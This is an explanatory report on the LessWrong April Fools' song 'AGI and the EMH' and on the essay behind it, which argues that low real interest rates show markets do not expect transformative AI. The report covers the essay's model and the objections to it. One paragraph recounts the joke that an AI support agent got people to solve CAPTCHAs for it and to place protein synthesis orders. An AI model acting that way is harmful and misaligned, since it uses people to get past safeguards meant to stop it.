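# "AGI and the EMH": the Fooming Shoggoths song and the essay on interest rates behind it

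## The song, the album and how listeners received them

"AGI and the EMH" is a song about interest rates and artificial intelligence (AI). It comes from *I Have Been A Good Bing*, an album of AI-generated music released on 1 April 2024 by the team behind LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices in financial markets already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market consistently.

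The song's words come almost unchanged from the opening summary of *AGI and the EMH*, an essay that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published in January 2023 with the subtitle "markets are not expecting aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years". They argue that people who expect AI to make them very rich, or to kill them, have little reason to save, and that interest rates rise when savings are scarce. Because long-term rates were low, they concluded that either such AI is a long way off or the markets have badly misjudged it. They posted the essay on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and had turned it into an academic paper by November 2023, but the song follows the original post.

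The track opens the "dance" half of the album, after seven "folk" songs. It is the eighth of 15 tracks and lasts 2 minutes 18 seconds, according to Album Blitz's album listing, *The Fooming Shoggoths*. The credit reads "feat. Basil Halperin, J. Zachary Mazlish, Trevor Chow", though none of the three sings or plays on it. The LessWrong team credited the writers of most of its source texts this way, and the other "featured" artists include the poet Allen Ginsberg, the AI company Anthropic and Godric Gryffindor, a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

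### The April Fools' band

As an April Fools' joke, the team presented the album as the work of a band called the Fooming Shoggoths. According to its release-day story, the staff of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, wanted to become cool but had no time to learn an instrument, so they looked for someone to pay instead. The only one to accept was a support-chat agent for Amazon's cloud-computing service, who had a band. The band wanted hardly any money, but asked for exposure and a few favours, such as reading CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and placing some protein synthesis orders that it had trouble getting approved. Regular LessWrong readers would have recognised these as tasks that a dangerous AI without hands might need people to do.

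"Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it overwhelms the world almost at once. Chow and colleagues use the word for scenarios in which humanity ends overnight, before markets can react. Farrell and Shalizi explain in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that a shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H.P. Lovecraft's novel *At the Mountains of Madness*, one of a race of artificial servants that rebelled against their creators. The image has become an internet meme for the alien thing behind a friendly chatbot, and the best-known version puts a smiley-face mask on the monster. In *Meme in AI*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, West (2024) quotes another member who credits it to the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest and dates it to December 2022. The album's title is a line that Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote in early 2023, just after telling a user that they had not been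 a good user.

### How the team made it

Suno, a service that turns lyrics and a short style description into a recording with vocals, generated the music. The team chose the texts, most of them LessWrong posts or writing that the forum's readers were likely to know, and people did most of the adapting into lyrics. LessWrong's *Fooming Shoggoths (I Have Been A Good Bing)* (2024), a playlist on Suno, has 18 songs, with style descriptions that range from a sea shanty with "gang vocals" to "Medieval EDM".

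The team spent most of its effort choosing which songs to keep. It estimated that it generated 3,000 to 4,000 songs to get 15 it was happy with, or roughly 200 to 270 for each one it kept. It also estimated that each song on the album took 5 to 10 hours, including dead ends, or 75 to 150 hours in total.

The tool gave users only loose control. They could extend a song from any point but could not replace a bad beginning while keeping a good middle or ending, so the team advised generating three versions of every prompt and dropping any that started badly. Stage directions in square brackets, such as a call for an instrumental solo, worked often enough to be worth including, and extra line breaks and ellipses changed the pacing. Some accidents stayed in the finished songs. In "Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco", which uses a text by the blogger Scott Alexander, the voice reads 65,000,000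 as "sixty-five thousand thousand", which at least one devoted listener had taken for a poetic choice.

### What the lyrics mean

The song begins, as the essay does, with "In this post, we point out", followed by a claim about timelines, which are estimates of how soon advanced AI will arrive ("short" means soon). The abbreviation AGI appears only in the title; the lyrics use "transformative AI", by which Chow and colleagues mean technology that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. For their calculations they use a more exact benchmark, economic growth of 30% a year or human extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in size in less than three years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

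According to the opening, short timelines would make real interest rates high whether people expect "unaligned or aligned AI". In the essay, aligned AI, which does what people want, causes the explosive growth, while unaligned AI kills everyone. The essay is interesting mostly because it is unusual for one economic indicator to respond in the same direction to both.

A real interest rate is an interest rate adjusted for inflation. Someone who lends at 5% while prices rise by 3% can buy only about 2% more at the end of the year, and that 2% is the real rate. Governments sell some bonds whose payments rise with prices, and the yield on these inflation-linked bonds (the annual return a buyer gets at the current price) directly measures the real rate. The song's next line states that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years are low. If the opening claim is right, these low rates need explaining,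 and the lyrics offer two possible explanations, numbered as in the essay.

The first, headed "Long(er) timelines", applies the efficient market hypothesis and describes markets as "highly effective information aggregators". Thousands of traders each know a little, and their buying and selling combines what they know into a price. In Chow and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, the current price is "almost certainly wrong", but nobody can tell whether it should be higher or lower. On this reading, low real interest rates amount to a forecast that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years.

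The other possibility is "market inefficiency", in which markets are "radically underestimating" how soon the technology will come and real rates are too low. In that case, philanthropists can borrow cheaply to do good now. A foundation that borrows for 30 years at a fixed rate keeps that rate even if market rates rise, and it can spend the money immediately, for instance on AI safety research. Anyone can also profit by betting that real rates will rise.

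That bet works because a bond, which is a loan that investors can sell to one another, loses value when interest rates rise. For example, a bond might promise a single payment of $100, in today's money, in 30 years. If lenders can earn a real return of 2% elsewhere, the bond is worth about $55 now, because $55 growing at 2% a year reaches $100 in 30 years. If the rate jumps to 5%, about $23 is enough to reach $100, so nobody will pay more than that for the bond, and its owner has lost more than half its value. A trader who saw the jump coming could have borrowed the bond, sold it for $55, bought it back for $23 and kept the difference, minus the cost of borrowing it.

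The next line, "So what is it?", is the only one in the song that is not in the essay's summary. The lyrics don't answer the question but repeat the summary from the beginning. After "one of two possibilities", the repeat omits the heading of the first possibility and the efficient market hypothesis, leaving only the end of a sentence about something "unlikely to be developed in the next 30-50 years". The second possibility is repeated in full, so the song ends on the bet that rates will rise, and a listener who heard only the second half might take it for investment advice. It is hard to tell whether anyone intended this. It could as easily be a by-product of extending a Suno track piece by piece.

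Apart from the added question and the cut, the lyrics follow the summary almost word for word, but they end before its argument begins. They never explain why the prospect of AI would push interest rates up, and their only figures are the 30 and 50 years. The song is also more neutral than its source because it omits Chow and colleagues' own leaning. They describe their belief in market efficiency as fairly strong, and answer "Probably!" to the question of whether people should take the market's view into account in their own forecasts. The song also leaves out their warning that their model is one of several a forecaster should consider.

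### The reception

Listeners liked the album, and "AGI and the EMH" was a minor part of its appeal. Every song on it passed 1,000 views on YouTube within nine days, a small audience by the standards of popular music but a respectable one for jokes about a forum's old posts. Around that time, a member of the team reported that daily listens were still at 70% of their peak, and attributed this mainly to people replaying songs they had saved rather than to the platforms' recommendations.

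In the long comment thread under the release, one listener named the track among three favourites, with "The Litany of Tarrrrrski", a pirate shanty about believing what is true, and "Nihil Supernum". Most comments about particular songs concerned others. The warmest notice from outside the forum was Qualia Research Institute's *The Musical Album of 2024 (v1)* (2024), a post from a group that studies consciousness. It describes getting goosebumps from "Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco" and praises three more songs, but not this one, before presenting a similar album made with Suno. Another listener had never really understood "More Dakka", an essay on doing more of whatever already works, until hearing it sung. "AGI and the EMH" is less likely to have that effect, since its lyrics leave out the step that needs explaining. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish do not appear to have commented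 on the song in public.

The livelier disagreement in the thread was about using AI to make the music. One listener wrote that several songs had brought them to tears, and saw the album as a way for small groups to get good art about the things they care about. A hobby musician conceded that nobody in the community would have found the time to record the backing tracks by hand, but disliked watching a hobby being automated, especially since the community was trying to prevent AI from taking over human life. Someone who had helped generate the music replied that they too had feelings about this and had not sorted them out. Others were less troubled. One compared music to baking, which people still enjoy at home although shops sell cakes, and another did not care who or what had made a beautiful thing. A more practical complaint was that Suno delivered a finished recording, in which nobody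 could re-record a voice or correct a passage.

The Fooming Shoggoths continued after the April album. In *Some thoughts on LessOnline*, the organisers of LessOnline, a conference for the forum's readers and writers, promised a dance concert led by the band, with many songs that were not on that album. After the 2025 conference, a listener asked in *When will the Fooming Shoggoths songs from LessOnline 2025 come out?* where to find the newer songs, and was told that they needed only another day or two of polishing but that time was short. The second album, *You Have Not Been a Good User*, later came out together with a remastered version of the first. Its maker explained that the first album had mainly set existing writing to music, whereas nearly all the lyrics on the second were new. One listener thought some of the remastered songs were worse than the originals, because they had small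 improvisations like those of a performer who has played the same song too many times.

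## The essay's case that markets do not expect transformative AI

The song states that the prospect of advanced AI would push up interest rates, but doesn't say why. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain this by consumption smoothing, people's wish to spread their spending evenly over time. An extra $100 is worth more to someone in a lean year than in a rich one, so people try to shift money from rich years to lean ones. For example, workers save for retirement, and medical students borrow against the salaries they expect to earn as doctors.

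If everyone expected AI to make them rich within ten years, they would, like the medical student, want to save less or borrow so they could spend some of their future wealth now. But every loan needs a lender, so interest rates would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. People who expected AI to kill them would also stop saving, since they would not live to use the money.

### The Ramsey rule

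Economists express this reasoning in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate over the same period (strictly of consumption, though the essay mostly uses economic growth). Time discounting, ρ (rho), is how much less people care about the future than the present, both because they are impatient and because they might die first. The positive number σ (sigma) measures how much people care about smoothing their spending over time. Doubling someone's spending halves the value to them of an extra dollar when σ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when σ is 2.

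Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. The rule then gives a real interest rate of 3% if the economy grows at 2% a year, and 31% if growth is certain to be 30%. With 30% growth, a lender will be 30% richer in a year, so a dollar then will be worth only about 77 cents to them in today's terms, or 76 cents after the discount for impatience. If they lend a dollar now, they need about $1.31 back to be no worse off.

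The risk of extinction raises the real interest rate through ρ. In the essay's example, a person thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and otherwise expects the same income as now. At a real interest rate of 0%, borrowing $10 is attractive because there is only a 50% chance of having to repay it, which makes the expected repayment $5. Borrowing stops being attractive when the rate reaches 100%, because the person would then owe $20 and the expected repayment would be $10.

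The argument that the risk of an AI disaster raises real interest rates works only if the disaster would kill everyone. The prospect of a disaster that left survivors in poverty would give people a reason to save more, and Chow and colleagues accept that economists expect such risks to lower real rates.

Actual rates were far below anything the Ramsey rule would give for an AI boom. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year, and no real rate in the essay's data had ever exceeded 5%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. A buyer who held it to maturity would lose about 70% of their purchasing power, and someone who expected to be either very rich or dead by 2071 would have little reason to accept that loss.

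### From AI forecasts to interest rates

The 31% figure applies only if everyone is certain of the boom. To allow for doubt, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. They set that chance at 2% a year until 2030, then 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052, based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had compared trends in computing power with estimates of what the human brain can do. If the AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is unaligned and everyone dies, a figure from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. If it is aligned, growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year.

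With these inputs, the model gives a real rate of 5.9% on a 30-year loan. Without the prospect of transformative AI, it gives 2.8%, already above the market rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute this excess to the model's simplicity, since it omits, for example, some precautionary saving. They rely instead on the gap of about three percentage points between the model's rates with and without transformative AI.

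The yearly chances of transformative AI add only three points to interest rates, while certain growth of 30% adds 28. The difference is large because people save for the futures in which they will need the money, and they still have a reason to save as long as AI might not come. A rough calculation made for this report shows where the three points come from. The yearly chances leave about a 37% probability that no transformative AI arrives in 30 years (0.98⁷ × 0.97⁷ × 0.96¹⁶). If a payment due in 30 years is worthless in every other case, because people are either dead or too rich to need it, it is worth 37% of what it would be in a world without transformative AI. A lender then needs about 3.4 points more interest each year to make up for that.

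This is also why alignment barely affects the result. The model gives 5.8% if the AI is certain to be aligned and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. An extra dollar would be worth very little to people who had become almost 14 times richer after ten years of 30% growth, and nothing to people who had died. The remaining difference comes mainly from cases where aligned AI arrives late and people have not had time to get very rich before the bond pays out. In this model, real interest rates can therefore help predict when transformative AI will come, but they give almost no information about whether it will be safe.

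Timing matters much more. The essay gives these increases in the 30-year real rate, compared with a world without transformative AI:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (the baseline) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The increase is roughly the yearly chance of AI arriving. A 50% chance within five years, for instance, is about 13% a year. Chow and colleagues conclude that the market was "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. The bottom two rows support this conclusion, because an increase of 6.5 or 13 points would be hard to miss even if the model had large errors.

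The evidence is much weaker against moderate forecasts. In the model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points to the real rate, but the model is off by 1.2 points even without AI. The 30-year real rate also rose two points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute that rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Their explanation is plausible, but the size of the rise shows how easily ordinary events could hide or mimic a moderate change in expectations about AI.

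Adding a 20% chance that the economy has stopped growing by 2053 to the model gives people a reason to save, and reduces the baseline increase in interest rates from about three percentage points to 2.1. The essay also considers whether AI might enrich only a small elite, in which case most people would go on saving. It argues that the wealthy have more influence on asset prices, so the elite's wish to spend early would dominate, and that an economy could not grow at 30% a year without broad benefits.

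### The evidence that growth and death affect saving

The argument depends on interest rates being connected with growth in practice, so Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, using data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. They then used this relationship to estimate growth over the next decade, which they described as taking it "far too seriously", and got averages of 2.6% a year in the United States and 0.7% in Britain.

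The data are limited, though. Inflation-linked bonds are a recent invention, and the US series begins in 1999, so by 2022 it covered only two complete, separate decades. The essay's charts make the sample look bigger than it is because they use overlapping ten-year periods and four countries whose growth moves together. The essay contains no formal statistical tests. The sample also includes no growth anywhere near 30%, so applying the relationship to transformative AI extends it far beyond the evidence.

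The essay also uses a larger sample, comparing 10-year interest rates in 39 countries since 1954 with each economy's growth over the following decade, without adjusting either for inflation. Higher rates again tended to precede faster growth. The essay treats this as weaker support, since inflation can obscure differences in real growth. A high rate can also reflect fear of default, as in Greece, where high rates preceded a slump.

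On whether the risk of extinction raises interest rates, the essay relies on studies of individuals who learned that they would live longer or shorter lives. There was no direct evidence, because nobody has a reliable measure of how extinction risk has changed. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them the real figure. In a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

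These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But one household can stop saving without affecting interest rates, and dropping out of college is different from selling bonds.

Cold War surveys might offer closer evidence of how people save when they expect extinction, but accounts of them conflict. The essay cites papers in which people who feared nuclear war saved less. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), says that most of the studies linked this fear to more saving, and that only a comparison of 19 countries linked it to less. One of these descriptions may be a mistake. Either way, the paper notes that even a full nuclear war would not necessarily kill everyone.

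### Why bonds rather than shares

Chipmakers' shares get far more attention than inflation-linked bonds, but in their 2023 paper Chow and colleagues give four reasons against using share prices to measure expectations about AI. Shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone, so fear of unaligned AI would lower their prices while hope of aligned AI might raise them, and the two effects could cancel out. Even safe AI might not enrich shareholders, because a company could have promised to give away its largest profits, or a government could seize them. The company that succeeds might not be listed on the stock market, as OpenAI was not.

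The remaining reason is that faster growth can lower share prices. A share's price is the present value of its future profits, which investors discount more heavily when interest rates are high. If σ is 2, an extra point of growth raises the Ramsey rule's interest rate by two points, so the heavier discount outweighs the extra profit. If σ is below 1, the extra profit outweighs the discount. Since economists disagree about σ, a rise in share prices could mean either more or less optimism about growth. The effect on bond prices is clearer because bond payments are fixed.

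### If the markets are right, and if they are wrong

Chow and colleagues lean towards thinking that markets are right and that transformative AI is probably further off than many AI researchers think. They support this with cases in which market prices seemed to reflect information before the public had it. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors apparently identified the company responsible before any official finding. In 1954 the shares of lithium producers rose by 461% after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests, and the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred that the bombs contained lithium.

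In both cases, somebody already knew the facts, and they mattered immediately to particular companies. This is weak evidence that markets can forecast a new technology 30 years ahead, and the essay lists tests of long-range forecasting as work still to do. Another difficulty, which Chow and colleagues credit to the economist Eugene Fama, is that nobody can test whether a price is right without a theory of what it should be. If investors do expect transformative AI and rates are still low, the Ramsey rule may be wrong.

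If the markets are wrong, the essay recommends betting that real rates will rise. The simplest way is to sell borrowed long-term government bonds, or to buy a fund that does this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about holding such a position. Chow and colleagues estimate the gain using duration, roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 would lose about 60% of its value if yields rose by three points.

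Chow and colleagues reach their estimate of $1 trillion in the same way. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, with an average duration of about 4. If yields rose by three percentage points, those bonds would lose 12% of their value, or $2.04 trillion. Long-term rates might rise without short-term ones, so they count only bonds with more than ten years to run, which account for 55% of the market's sensitivity to interest rates. That leaves about $1.1 trillion, which they round down.

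This is what all bondholders together would lose. No trader could earn more than a small part of it, because selling bonds on that scale would push yields up. Duration also overstates the effect of large changes in yield. For a single payment due in 20 years, a rise in the yield from 1.6% to 4.6% reduces the price by about 44%, compared with the 60% calculated from duration. Chow and colleagues give the figure only as an order of magnitude, and the mistake would be enormous even at half the size.

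The bet can also fail when the forecast behind it is right. Rates might fall first, and a trader who cannot afford to keep the position open would have to close it at a loss. If AI killed everyone overnight, rates would never have time to rise. Borrowing money and spending it now avoids this last problem, because the borrower benefits whether or not rates rise. Chow and colleagues call this "impatient philanthropy" when the money goes to good causes.

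### What changed in the academic version

The 2023 paper is more cautious than the essay. It omits the trading advice, the $1 trillion estimate, and the calculation that turned Cotra's forecasts into a rate of 5.9%. The essay claimed that aligned AI would raise real rates "under every mainstream economic model", but the paper covers a wider range of models and identifies some in which aligned AI would not raise them.

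In one of these exceptions, people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's, so a boom that enriches everyone equally gives no one a reason to save less. In another, AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, so an extra dollar stays valuable however rich people become. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates in both cases. If the public does not foresee transformative AI, neither the boom nor the risk of extinction affects rates, unless traders in financial markets foresee it.

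The paper also has much better data. Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries to compare real rates, less an allowance for default risk, with the growth forecasters expected at the time. Real rates were higher where expected growth was higher, and tended to rise when expected growth rose. On average, an extra point of expected growth went with a real rate about half a point higher. Taken literally, that would halve the essay's σ and reduce the rise in real rates if 30% growth were certain from 28 points to about 15.

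However, changes in expected growth accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The paper also claims that higher expected growth causes higher rates, but the November 2023 draft had no finished test of this. The section meant to provide one, using news about patents, ended with "In progress".

The paper later became *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), whose abstract, dated December 2024, repeats the claim about causes. The paper was revised in June 2026. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, still list it as a working paper and summarise its argument much as the original essay did.

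*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes the new version as reporting that real rates across countries are correlated with both the growth people expected and the growth that followed. The new version's appendix covers models in which faster growth leaves rates unchanged or lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi also credit the new version with the point that AI could lower real rates by making the future less certain, since people who do not know whether they will be richer or poorer save more as a precaution.

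## Objections to the essay and the authors' replies

The essay drew long comment threads on both forums, and Chow and colleagues entered it in the 2023 AI worldviews contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The academic version then gave other economists a model to extend or dispute. Halperin, by then an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, was still discussing it in 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. The argument convinced only one of the two hosts of an economics podcast that covered the paper.

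### Have bond traders thought about AI?

The leading critic on the forums argued that bond prices don't reflect any view about transformative AI because bond traders don't have one. The critic said the stock market is good at predicting which companies will succeed because many people study companies' products and managers, and those who do it well get more money to trade with, but that nobody does the same for AI and interest rates. According to the critic, trading firms' internal messages would contain no estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and the occasional trader who had one would control too little money to affect the price. If so, the market cannot be "decisively rejecting" short timelines.

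Defenders replied that the reason for the mistake doesn't matter. If transformative AI is near, a trader who has never thought about it misses the same profit as one who has considered and dismissed it, and people have a strong incentive to look for what others ignore. This is a reasonable default, since few people beat the market for long, but it is a general argument about markets and is no evidence that anyone had looked.

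One of the essay's authors added that a small minority of traders can set the price, because the best-informed traders have the most to gain from trading. A sceptic then asked for a description of a world in which market prices predict AGI within 30 years even though most hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires think it is a fringe idea. The sceptic suggested that the majority, who have more money, would take the other side of every trade. Another sceptic pointed to the 2020 American election, when well-informed gamblers made large profits because so many others kept betting that Donald Trump would overturn the result. The author answered that government bond markets are far larger than political betting sites, some of which limit each bet to a few hundred dollars. A larger market attracts more experts, but moving its prices also takes more money.

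An exchange about Jane Street, a large trading firm, exposed a gap in the argument about incentives. One commenter said that plenty of people there read LessWrong, so the idea had reached professionals. Another replied that nobody at Jane Street makes bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. An employee who wanted to would have to leave and find backers with hundreds of millions of dollars. A comment on the appendix in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue against using share prices makes a similar point. Fund managers earn their pay by picking investments that outperform others, and no client pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Some hedge funds specialise in interest rates, but their investors rarely wait decades for results.

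One LessWrong reader tried to make the bet with futures, which are contracts whose payout depends on interest rates on a later date. The reader spent nearly two months offering to sell a December 2032 contract at lower and lower prices, concluded that nobody was watching it, and settled for a September 2029 contract.

Another commenter thought that many investors probably had a rough estimate for the next five or perhaps ten years, but that almost nobody had one for 30. If so, the essay's subtitle claims too much by referring to 30 years. The essay's claim about the next ten years would still hold, and that is also the period for which the model's predictions are large enough to be hard to miss.

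The objection has weakened since January 2023. By 2026 the chair of the US Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, was predicting that AI would lower prices in the long term, according to *AI could send interest rates higher*, a Blockworks financial newsletter. Anyone who trades government bonds now needs some view of AI's effect on the economy. But traders can have a view about productivity without having estimated the probability of 30% growth or extinction.

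### The dispute over Covid-19

Critics cited the Covid-19 pandemic as a recent case in which markets missed something that attentive amateurs had seen. On 26 January 2020, a post on the EA Forum argued that people should worry about the new virus. A journalist who took part in the thread had published a warning by 6 February and was already discussing with housemates what to stock up on. American share prices did not begin to crash until 20 February.

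A defender of the markets replied that shares had stopped rising in early January, and that the crash came three weeks before the general public recognised the threat. The defender added that the amateurs had been less far-sighted than they remembered, since only one participant in a mid-January forecasting tournament had put the chance of more than 10,000 deaths above 50%. Another commenter found from the case counts that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. On this account, investors had been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading internationally, and sold as soon as they had it.

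A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter for a 30-year bond. Investors' waiting for proof is a bigger problem for Chow and colleagues, whose argument depends on investors acting on a forecast years in advance. If investors treat AI as they treated the virus, rates will stay low until growth has visibly sped up, and low rates before then are weak evidence of when it will.

### Can someone who expects AI soon profit from it?

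A later critic on the EA Forum accepted the essay's assumption that transformative AI would leave everyone either dead or very rich, but argued that low interest rates would still be no evidence of when it will arrive. Rates could rise because people save less, or because informed investors bet on a rise. The critic thought that informed investors could not cause people to save less and had no reason to make the bet.

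Even the richest investors cannot spend enough to move interest rates. The world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion, and people save between a quarter and a third of global output each year. By the critic's estimate, tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved.

The critic objects that the bet ties up money until money is useless, and imagines a machine that will pay out $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. On the last day before AI arrives, the machine is worthless to its owner, who is about to be dead or too rich to care. So nobody would pay for it the day before that, except in the hope of selling it to a greater fool. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the machine is worth nothing today, even if everyone knows exactly what it will pay.

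A bet against bonds differs from this machine because it pays when rates rise, which could be years before the AI arrives. Chow and colleagues therefore say that anyone who refuses the bet must believe both that AI will take over almost overnight and that markets are very bad at predicting events. The critic answers that the bet then depends on other people. Most savers would have to notice that AI is close while the winner still has time to enjoy the money, and respond by saving less. If they feared for their jobs, they might save more. On this view, interest rates resemble a poll of "upper middle class consumers in the US and EU".

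The critic slightly overstates the point, since bond prices can fall before anyone saves less if investors expect higher rates later. But those investors still need a reason to expect higher rates, so the bet depends on what others come to believe before AI arrives. The bet is therefore least attractive to people who expect AI soonest. Someone who expects it in 25 years can wait two decades for other investors to change their minds, but someone who expects it in three has almost no time, although the gain would be larger if the market did move.

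Waiting is also expensive. A LessWrong reader found that it cost between 4% and 6.4% a year to borrow shares in a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds and sell them. At 5% a year, the borrowing fees would use up a 44% gain in about nine years.

The essay's other suggestion, to borrow now at a fixed rate and spend the money, holds up better. It pays even if the market never corrects, and the critic agreed that people working on catastrophic risks could use cheap loans. But it does little to support the inference from low rates to long timelines, because a foundation that borrowed $100 million would benefit if it was right about AI but would have no visible effect on a market with $17 trillion of government bonds.

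Few people can borrow on that scale. One commenter pointed out that lenders already deal with terminally ill people who want to borrow for a massive party, mostly by refusing to make large unsecured loans. The closest an ordinary household can come is taking out a bigger mortgage.

Another participant objected that believers in short timelines had already made a lot of money by buying shares in companies like Nvidia. They had ignored interest rates because shares offered better returns, and they thought property might still matter after AGI. The critic agreed, having adopted the essay's starker assumption only for the sake of argument. But if money keeps some of its value after AGI, which is what makes the bet on higher rates worth taking, people also have a reason to save, and their saving would reduce the rise in rates.

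### Would transformative AI raise rates at all?

The objections so far accept that rates would rise if enough people saw transformative AI coming. Nicholas Decker disputes this in a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in its January 2025 post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*. Growth gives people more of what they already buy, but also better things and entirely new ones. If AI greatly improves what a dollar can buy, an extra dollar could be worth more in the future than it is now, even to someone who is richer by then. People would then save more, and interest rates would fall. For example, someone who expected AI to produce an expensive cure for ageing might give up many holidays to afford it.

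After ten years of 30% growth, with the essay's value of σ, an extra dollar would be worth only about a fourteenth as much to people as it is now. New goods would have to make each dollar about 14 times as useful to cancel that out, and more useful still to make rates fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of growth, but Decker's argument that rates would fall goes further than their 2023 paper.

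A reader on LessWrong questioned whether bond yields would measure the real rate correctly, since AI might make prices fall for years. American inflation-linked bonds always repay at least their original value, so their owners would then earn more than the quoted yield. The authors called this one of the most interesting comments they had received, but expected central banks to prevent such a fall in prices. British inflation-linked bonds don't have this guarantee, so the guarantee can't explain why Britain could sell a 50-year bond at a yield of −2.4%.

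### Two models with opposite results

The economist Caleb Maresca has built one model in which the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates far above the essay's figures, and another in which it lowers them almost to zero. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about who can buy what.

Maresca (2025) describes the first model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In this model, AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour is proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is the capital it owns when AI arrives, K is the average across households, and λ measures how strongly wealth affects the share. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and the model is equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model with the risk of extinction removed. If λ is 1, a household with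 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

Maresca calculated interest rates using two sets of timelines, one based on Cotra's forecasts and one on those of Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users expected AGI sooner:

| Importance of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
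| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

People in this model save heavily, which would normally push interest rates down. Rates rise instead because only capital, such as a stake in a business, counts towards a household's share of AI labour, and bonds do not. Everyone wants to borrow to buy more capital, so the rate on loans rises until borrowing is no longer worthwhile. Because the households are identical, they all give up spending for years and end with the shares they would have had anyway, which Maresca compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

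The savings rate starts at around 80% of output, a prediction that Maresca admits is extreme. The result also depends heavily on how bonds are treated. If bonds counted towards the share of AI labour too, people would be as keen to hold them as capital, and the gap between the interest rate and the return on capital would disappear.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* quotes the abstract of the second paper, from 2026. In the paper, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall for bonds of every length, though only slightly, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

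This time, some households own shares and will gain from AI, while others live on their wages and have no access to risky investments. The wage earners expect AI to take their income, so they save in what Maresca, quoted by Blockworks, calls "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They can put these savings only in safe bonds, and because they will accept almost any return, they set the bonds' price.

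This reverses the essay's result because the interest rate in the Ramsey rule depends on growth in bond buyers' own spending. With the essay's values, the rate is 12% if the economy grows at 11% and everyone shares in the growth. If bond buyers instead expect their own spending to shrink by 1% a year, the rate is zero, however fast the economy grows.

The rate can stay that low only if something stops the shareholders from borrowing the workers' savings at almost no interest to buy more shares. The very high equity premium suggests that the risk deters them. The essay's argument that the elite's wish to spend early would dominate makes sense if everyone trades in the same markets, but not if workers set the price of safe bonds.

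The rich may not want to spend early either. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from an AI boom go mainly to wealthy households, who save a larger share of their money than others. Their extra savings lower interest rates, even if nobody becomes poorer.

Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Wachter and Wachter, whose result falls between them, estimate that AI will raise long-term growth to about 7% a year, with a substantial risk of a quite different outcome, and that the safe interest rate will rise by only about half a percentage point. A rise that small would be very hard to detect, since the 30-year real rate moved by two points in 2022 alone.

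### What the authors concede

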